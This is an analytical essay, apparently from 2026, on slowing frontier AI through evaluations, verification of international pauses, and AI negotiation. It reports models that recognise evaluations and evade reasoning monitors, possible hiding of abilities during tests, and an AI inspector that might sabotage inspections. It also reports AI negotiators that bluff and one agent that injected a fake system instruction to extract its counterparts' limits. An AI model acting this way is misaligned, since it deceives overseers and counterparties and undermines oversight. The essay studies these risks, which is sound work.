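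Philipp's experience suggests that good feedback matters a great deal even after training. When the project switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, quality did not noticeably change, and Philipp concluded that the strength of the feedback limits what agents can be trusted to achieve. This was one project, with no controlled comparison.

General-purpose proof tools will probably help both careful software makers and developers racing to build stronger AI. A cautious funder could favour work on specifications for particular safety properties, such as containing a model. These specifications would help the racing developers less than a large collection of checked programming problems, which developers could use to train a model for almost any commercial task.

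### What tests can miss

When there is no specification to prove an AI model against, developers rely on evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts.

Bova and colleagues model this asymmetry. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests have a detection rate, r, for each unit of the scale and never raise false alarms. If r is constant, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is e^(−rd), where d is how far the model is past the threshold. If r varies, the sum of the rates over that distance replaces rd.

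The numbers are illustrative. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce the paper's results for a weaker and a stronger set of tests. The table gives the chance of missing the crossing even after a model has reached level 10:

| | Weaker tests (r = 0.5) | Stronger tests (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, same rate throughout | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| Threshold at 5, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 9% |
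| Threshold at 8, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | 82% |

In the bottom row, excellent tests for lesser dangers make no difference, because nobody has built good tests for the danger that matters. Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce such gaps, since companies put most of their resources into deploying new models quickly. They recommend dividing effort between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones. A cautious developer can use a delay to build tests for the more severe dangers.

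A developer that tests more thoroughly may get little credit for it, because a clean result looks the same whether the tests were strong or weak. In the middle row, if one model in five is at level 10 and the rest are below the threshold, the stronger tests give 82% of models a clean result, and about 2% of those are dangerous. The weaker tests clear 88%, of which about 9% are dangerous. A customer who sees only whether a developer found dangerous capabilities will slightly favour the one with weaker tests, because its models get a clean result more often. As in the market for lemons, buyers can't judge quality, which gives regulators a reason to set the tests themselves or to require developers to publish how thorough their tests were.

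### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its November models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes the finding about monitors in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and thinks it safe to assume that future versions will always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

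A fall in such signs would not necessarily be reassuring. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of evaluations or might reveal its awareness less often. Forkast also reports that Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model reasoned at length. These figures do not measure how often awareness changed a model's behaviour. But a model that hides its abilities when it recognises a test lowers the detection rate, perhaps most for the severe dangers that testers most want to find. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

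Researchers may be able to get around this by examining a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information in the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

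Such tools are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team judged in December that they were not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. For now, they can help a cautious developer find problems, but they cannot justify releasing a model the developer would otherwise hold back.

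Outsiders have even less evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies across many situations. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and an assessment of current ones. The report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken both kinds of evidence.

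METR reviewed that part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms. A regulator that wanted to reward careful developers would need reviewers who could test the models themselves and publish the results without the developer's permission.

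## Verifying that rivals keep to a limit

Compliance verification means checking that another party keeps to an agreed limit. A shared rule may not last if its members cannot tell who is following it. METR could review Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic allowed it to, but a company or country that is breaking an agreement will be less willing to allow a review.

### Why unchecked restraint breaks down

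Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that could both pause AI development. Each country's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on what both of them do:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race. But each gets more by advancing, whatever the other does, so without checks they race and get 1.0 each.

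Checks help if they expose a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. The cheat then gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of exposure in time is q, cheating is worth an average of 3.2 − 2.2q. This falls to 2.5, the payoff from an honest pause, when q reaches about 32%. Inspectors can therefore make cheating unattractive even if they miss two cheats in three. A nervous government might want a much higher chance of exposure, because a rival that overrated its ability to hide might cheat anyway, and at 32% it would succeed 68% of the time.

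### The 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Tests in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries could collect without entering Soviet territory. An underground test mainly produced a seismic signal, and seismologists far away could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviets had offered two or three and regarded inspectors as potential spies.

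The difficulty of verification only partly explains why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Large underground explosions were easier to identify, and in 1960 the United States had proposed banning those above a certain seismic magnitude. The treaty could have included such a limit but didn't. American and Soviet weapons designers wanted to go on testing, and President Kennedy won over American military leaders partly by promising an active underground programme. The two countries went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests. Better seismology would have removed one objection to a complete ban without making either side want it.

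The treaty showed that rivals can agree on the part of a problem they can check from a distance. For AI, that part is probably the largest data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matches its owner's description and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The report proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat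 all six.

An agreement that limited only chips would leave developers free to find better ways of using them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research itself. Taken together, the two works give a rough picture of what is ready:

| What inspectors would check | Possible methods | What exists | What is missing |
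|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registries, inspections, security features inside chips | Nuclear inspection as a model; basic security features in some chips | Features that can resist a state that owns the chips |
| Data centres | Power meters, traffic recorders | Some suitable equipment, perhaps | Tamper-proof versions and computers that both sides trust to analyse the data |
| Training runs | Rerunning samples of the work, reviewing the code | Early methods | Reliable ways to spot faked code and data |
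| Internal models | Tests of ability, monitoring of use | Companies' own tests and monitoring | Proof that inspectors have seen every model and every use |
| Research | Whistleblowers, interviews, AI code review | Whistleblower schemes, interviews, code-scanning tools | Proof that the reviewer saw all the code |

The first row draws on the methods the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to track nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, inspections and power monitoring highly for a treaty because they resemble those methods. Negotiators would still have to decide which chips the treaty covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) deals with specialised AI chips and leaves open whether somebody could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards.

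Inspectors could use power meters to help check whether a data centre has declared all its computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its power use over 30 days suggests they were all busy. The owner then has to account for 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and conclude that it needed only 240,000, the remaining 60,000 chip-days are equivalent to 2,000 chips doing undeclared work for the whole 30 days.

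Bookkeeping of this kind cannot rule out small experiments. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide the work of 500 chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

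But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project will often want a big cluster eventually. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for important new methods. A secret project could still invent such a method, but inspectors might recognise it if the project used it on the largest known computers.

A hidden data centre would also escape that check, and Scher considers this the hardest problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would help account for known chips, but it does not cover finding undeclared ones. Finding those would fall mostly to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors could follow up their leads if a treaty let them visit any site at short notice. The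 Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to demand such visits, though none has used it.

### What AI adds

Human inspectors can read only a sample of a laboratory's records. An AI system could check all the code, experiment logs and sensor data as they arrived, and call in a person only when something looked wrong. Scher thinks automated methods like this would be the best way to monitor organisations that have declared themselves.

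An AI inspector might also keep secrets better than a human expert, who cannot forget a rival's code after reading it. The AI could read the code on a secure computer, report only whether it found a banned training method, and then lose its memory of everything else.

Arms control offers a simpler example of an inspection that reveals little. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. It also notes that no comparable instrument can measure in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is weaker for a limit on chips or large training runs, which leave physical traces.

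Some parts of an AI inspector already exist. Programmers use AI to review code, and many AI companies screen requests to their models for forbidden uses. It is much harder to prove to a suspicious foreign government that the inspector saw everything, that nobody tampered with it and that no cleverly written code could fool it. Scher adds that the AI itself might try to sabotage the inspection.

False alarms could be just as troublesome. An AI inspector that checked 10,000 computing jobs a month and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise ten false alarms. Somebody would have to look into them, and would then see the material the inspector was supposed to keep confidential. Gan's model leaves this problem out, since every finding in it is true.

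### The transparency dilemma

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons even though arming is expensive. Each side needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure the rival is complying, but seeing that much may also teach it how to attack. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove the country had disarmed could also have helped its enemies plan a strike.

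A state that opens its AI programme to inspection could help rivals steal its models or bomb its data centres. An AI inspector that kept what it saw confidential would mainly reduce the risk of theft, because nobody on the other side would need to see the models or the code. It would do less to prevent bombing, because inspectors cannot tell whether a country has undeclared chips unless they know where the declared ones are. Revealing locations may not matter much for big commercial data centres, since rivals can already see them. It would matter more for military sites, which a government is least likely to declare.

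Many yes-or-no answers together can also reveal a lot. Someone who can ask whether a training run was bigger than any size they name can identify its size from among a million possibilities with 20 questions. The countries would therefore need to agree on the questions beforehand. They would also need to agree on what happens after an AI inspector reports a violation, because if the accused government denied it, the other side would have no evidence to show anyone.

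Companies face a milder form of this dilemma, where the danger is that competitors will catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore trust METR about the evidence they can't see. Governments would have to trust an AI inspector in the same way if it reported only its verdict, and they would have more to lose.

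### Spying and concealment

Verification equipment could also be used for spying. A device that records the traffic between chips has access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, and a hidden flaw in it would expose them to a foreign agency. Some security features could let outsiders switch chips off. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties should have to approve any such action, and that monitoring should cover only large-scale computing. Scher warns that governments could use the more intrusive methods, such as monitoring researchers' computers, for political repression. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk.

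AI would also help countries that cheat. Rival countries would both want to examine an AI inspector before trusting it, but a country with its own copy could test disguised programs on it until one passed. Power meters are safer in this respect, because knowing how a meter works does not reduce the electricity a training run needs. Physical checks therefore seem a better foundation for an agreement than AI judgement. AI could still search the records from those checks for suspicious patterns.

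Automated research would also weaken the human checks, because fewer people would need to know about a secret project. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 20 people has an 82% chance. On the other hand, Scher expects that inspectors could closely monitor the AIs doing the research with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise.

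### How long an agreement could last

Gan's model shows why checks that are good enough when a pause begins may not be later. In the main example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Its progress slows because it comes mostly from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer of those are left as it gets closer. So the leader has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

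However, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore catch up faster, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved. The leader then has less time to respond, so it needs inspections that find cheating sooner, and these cost more.

If inspections expose a cheat m times a month on average, the chance that they expose one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches the necessary 32% when mw is 0.383. Gan sets the cost of inspections to each country at 27 × m, in the same units as the payoffs. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

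| Months into the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Inspection bill for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Just after month 18.9, the cost of inspections rises above 1.5, the value of the agreement, though inspections could still deter cheating. If they cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, the leader is due to restart before a cheater could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If inspections cost twice as much, their cost would start at 1.72, so the countries would never agree to pause.

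The halved cost of inspection shows what a good AI inspector might contribute, but faster growth in computing would work against it. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be sustained only through month 10.9. There is also less time when rivals are closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not start an agreement at the original cost of inspection, though they could at half that cost. An agreement can also last longer if it requires both countries to do the same safety research, since a safer pause is worth more to them. In Gan's example, this moves the agreement's limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

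These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection, and says that no evidence guided the values each country places on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, although in the simulation behind it, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The cost of inspection includes only resources. If the model also counted the danger of attack that Coe and Vaynman describe, cooperation would end sooner or never begin.

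The direction of the result seems more reliable than the dates. In every variation Gan tried in which the countries had any time to respond, that time was shorter after two years than at the start. So a pause that stops research but lets countries keep installing chips becomes harder to police. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would probably need limits on new chips, much cheaper inspections or both.

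### Proposals in 2026

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter argues that the world lacks the means to slow down together, and it asks for that option rather than an immediate slowdown. IFP, an American policy institute, has since recommended that the United States use its talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures.

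In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI that is a step toward this arrangement. In later steps, companies in democracies would agree on limits, which antitrust law may obstruct, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

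Embedded evaluators would be in a good position to notice a secret training run. But they would depend on the company for access, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests they might not be able to publish much of what they found. They would also learn nothing about a rival that refused to admit them.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The six American companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum standards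 for their controls by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does not limit speed, so a company could not learn from a clean audit whether its rivals had sped up. The audits could still be useful preparation, because auditors already familiar with the laboratories could later check compliance with a limit on training. According to the accord, its steps might become law.

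### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on speed also requires a measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in November for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its own measurements, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

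Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, releasing Anthropic's measurements too but arguing that perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of the finished model's capability. Laboratories could also game the measure, or respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

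*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example that supports Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as equally capable. Perplexity may still be a better measure than computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it because developers now make much of their progress by using computing power more efficiently.

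Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measurements. Perplexity is easy for an inspector to measure. The inspector could give a model text that its developer had never seen, and report only whether the model had crossed the limit. But the inspector would still need to know that this was the developer's best model, and finding models that a developer wants to hide is harder than measuring them.

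### China's objections

A common rule for American companies would leave out their main foreign rivals. China's foreign ministry responded within two days to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports a spokesman's warning that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt international efforts to govern AI. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) links the response to another part of Amodei's essay, where he urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger.

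Some Chinese experts object to slowing down at all. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Better inspections would not persuade someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary. That would take evidence of danger that Chinese scientists accepted, or perhaps produced themselves.

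The objection to chip restrictions may be easier to address. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by 10% gives the leader about 0.6 more months to respond to cheating. But restrictions that protect the leader can also make an agreement harder to keep, because the follower has less reason to honour it if it expects to do badly in a race. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the last month in which the model can support cooperation falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some of its broad bans with checks on how foreign buyers use their chips, which would give China something to gain from letting inspectors in.

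## Negotiation

To trade looser export controls for inspections, the two governments would have to agree on which chips, sites and checks the deal covered. Such talks can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. AI agents already bargain for companies, and researchers have tested AI mediators on groups of people who disagree. How much these tools help a cautious actor depends on what is blocking the deal and on how caution affects bargaining power.

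### Why good deals fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war, and the stronger has an 80% chance of winning. War is worth 70 on average to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 to fighting.

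Fearon gives two main reasons why they might miss such a deal. One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If the weaker state has a secret weapon and thinks it would win half the time, it will demand at least 40. The stronger state still demands 70, so the two demands add up to more than the territory is worth. The weaker state could announce its weapon, but it would say the same if it were bluffing. The other is that a state may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the AI race and describes untrustworthy promises as the more likely cause of a pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence.

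In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every trade that would benefit both. The theorem assumes that both are free to walk away, that they receive no subsidy and that their possible valuations overlap. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, half of all pairs would gain from trading. Under the best possible procedure, only 28% of pairs trade, because the buyer's valuation has to exceed the seller's by at least $25. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains.

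An AI mediator faces the same limit if it can't check what each side tells it. It could do better if both sides let it read their accounts or training records in confidence, as an AI inspector might.

AI could help more directly when negotiators have too many issues to work through in the time available. Ten issues with four options each make more than a million possible packages, far more than two teams of diplomats could discuss. Given how much each side values each option, a program could score every package and find those in which each side concedes what matters less to it.

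Companies already use AI to save time in negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among those that use AI agents for supplier deals. A laboratory in a hurry could use such agents to buy chips and electricity faster, so the time saved doesn't by itself favour cautious actors.

### Patience and fear

Cautious actors are often willing to wait, which helps them in bargaining, but they may also be more afraid of what happens if talks fail, which hurts them.

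In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Each round of delay shrinks its value to each party by that party's discount factor. Suppose the patient side's factor is 0.95 and the impatient side's is 0.80. Let x be the share the patient side keeps when it proposes, and y the share the impatient side keeps when it proposes. Each offers just enough to stop the other from waiting a round to make its own proposal:

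- The patient side must offer 0.80y, so 1 − x = 0.80y.
- The impatient side must offer 0.95x, so 1 − y = 0.95x.

Solving these gives x = 0.20/0.24, so the patient side gets 83% if it moves first. It still gets 79% if it moves second.

In John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, being averse to risk reduces a party's share. Nash showed that, under certain conditions of fairness and consistency, the parties should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains in utility, meaning how much they value what they get. Suppose one side values money in proportion to the amount, and the other values it by its square root. The second side is risk-averse, so it would accept a guaranteed $25 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the first side gets a share x of the money, the product is x · √(1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3, so the risk-averse side gets one third.

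A cautious laboratory could wait longer than a rival that must launch a product this quarter, but it may also concede a lot to avoid a breakdown that would restart a race. If both sides were equally averse to risk, for example if each valued money by its square root, they would split a sum equally. Evidence that makes the rival equally afraid of failure would therefore improve the cautious laboratory's terms and make a deal more likely.

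### Faster rounds and stalling

If AI makes each round of offers much shorter, less value is lost between rounds. In Rubinstein's model, this removes the advantage of moving first but not the advantage of patience. If the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80 are monthly and the rounds shrink to seconds, the patient side gets about 81% no matter who makes the first offer.

That assumes that nothing changes during the talks except what each side loses by waiting. Suppose instead that one side keeps building while the other pauses. A deal is worth 100 in total, and each side starts with a fallback of 30, which is what it would get if talks collapsed. If they agreed immediately and split the remaining 40 equally, each would get 50. But each month of talks raises the builder's fallback by 2 and lowers the other side's by 2. After ten months the fallbacks are 50 and 10, so splitting the remaining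 40 equally gives the builder 70 and the side that paused 30. If AI agents finished the talks in a week, the builder would gain only about half a unit.

Fast negotiation therefore protects an actor that shows restraint during the talks. It also makes it easier for both sides to agree to stop building until the talks end, since a week's pause delays them far less than a ten-month one. But a side that is still building has a reason to stall, and nobody can make it use a fast agent. Most delays in reaching a treaty also come from steps other than exchanging offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) points out that a round between AI agents takes seconds, while human review and approval set the actual pace.

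### What makes an AI agent bargain well

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. The total had passed 180,000 by the time the study appeared in a journal in 2026.

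Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less total value for the two sides. One agent, instructed to be ruthless and to care only about winning, did badly because others kept walking away. Entrants chose their own instructions, so the warm agents may have done well partly for other reasons. Still, an actor that mainly wants to prevent a race could benefit from accepting somewhat worse terms for a better chance of agreement.

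Another agent sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, the agent asked them to list their offers from opening to final, and promised that it would not see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent, though its counterparts rated it among the worst to deal with. A government should therefore be wary of telling its AI negotiator the worst terms it would accept. The overall winner instead prepared for every negotiation by working through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away.

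Liang and Xu tested whether patience also helps AI agents in bargaining. In their game, a buyer who privately knows whether demand is high or low bargains with a seller over a quantity and a price. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations of up to ten rounds, and in most of them the researchers told both agents each side's discount factor. When the same model played both sides, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71% of the gains, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40%. The theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so patience helped less than expected.

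However, the agents' patience was set only by their instructions. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if the instructions gave it as 0.9. A hasty actor could likewise instruct its agent to bargain as patiently as a cautious actor's agent. The agents in the experiment took the stated figure as fact, but a real rival could ask for evidence of patience, such as how long the actor had held back a product.

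AI agents also bluff. Liang and Xu found that buyers with high demand imitated buyers with low demand in about 14% of their turns, on average. So replacing human negotiators with AI does not remove the misrepresentation Fearon described.

AI agents also do not reliably find the complicated trades that people miss. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents bargaining over several issues could mostly work out what the other side wanted but failed to use this knowledge over several turns. Opening offers and short-term accommodation influenced the outcome more. Giving agents a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. It may work better to have a separate program search for good packages and leave the conversation to the agent.

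### Whether stronger models win more

If the best model always got the best terms, AI negotiation would favour whoever led the AI race, cautious or not. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them without human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

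For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs at 4.05. A small regulator that negotiated through a cheap model might never learn that it had gotten a worse deal.

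In an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. There too, the more capable models generally did better as both buyers and sellers, and larger versions of the same model beat smaller ones. But the agents bargained only over price, so one side's gain was always the other's loss.

Liang and Xu's results are more mixed. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger GPT-5.2 got 65% of the gains when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. But capability predicted shares poorly between companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller against the best models from Google and OpenAI, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Liang and Xu also report that capability explains just 8% of the variation in shares that their experimental conditions account for, compared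 with 90% for patience. However, those figures come from games in which a model played against itself, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a strong model meets a weak one.

Specialised software may also beat frontier general-purpose models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier models and statistical programs built for the task. The statistical programs gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

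These experiments suggest that a better model gives a modest advantage in ordinary haggling, and that an actor some months behind in AI need not be helpless. Using a very weak agent is riskier than being slightly behind. The weakest group of models in Liang and Xu's main experiment produced contracts that lost money for one side 19% of the time, while the strongest group never did. All these models are now at least a generation old, and none of the experiments involved talks between states, where the side ahead in AI might use a model that nobody else had seen. If the other side feared this, it could refuse to let AI bargain for either side, or insist that both use the same mediator.

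### AI mediators

The best-known trial of AI mediation tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a divisive political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statement with the broadest predicted support, criticised it and then received a revised version. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

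The advantage over people was small, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. More importantly, nobody had to give anything up. Participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, but a laboratory discussing a limit on its own research would have reasons to mislead the mediator. The trial is good evidence that AI can draft wording that people with different views will accept, which negotiators often need, but it doesn't show that AI can settle a conflict of interests.

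A mediator might also favor one side without anyone intending it. In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer got 91% of the gains when Qwen3-Max played both roles and 38% when GPT-5.2 did. Two governments choosing a mediator could test it on mock disputes with the roles reversed and check whether the same side kept winning. They would also need to protect it from the trick that made agents reveal their offers in the tournament, because a mediator may know both sides' limits.

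### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a deal that states might reach through better negotiation. Two states are racing to develop a powerful form of AI, and any research risks an accident that harms both. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The leader is sure to develop the AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

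If the leader simply pays the laggard to stop racing, the deal can break down. The leader could stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard was no longer a threat. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing before then, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

The pact fails under several conditions:

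- The gap is too small, so the laggard would rather try to win.
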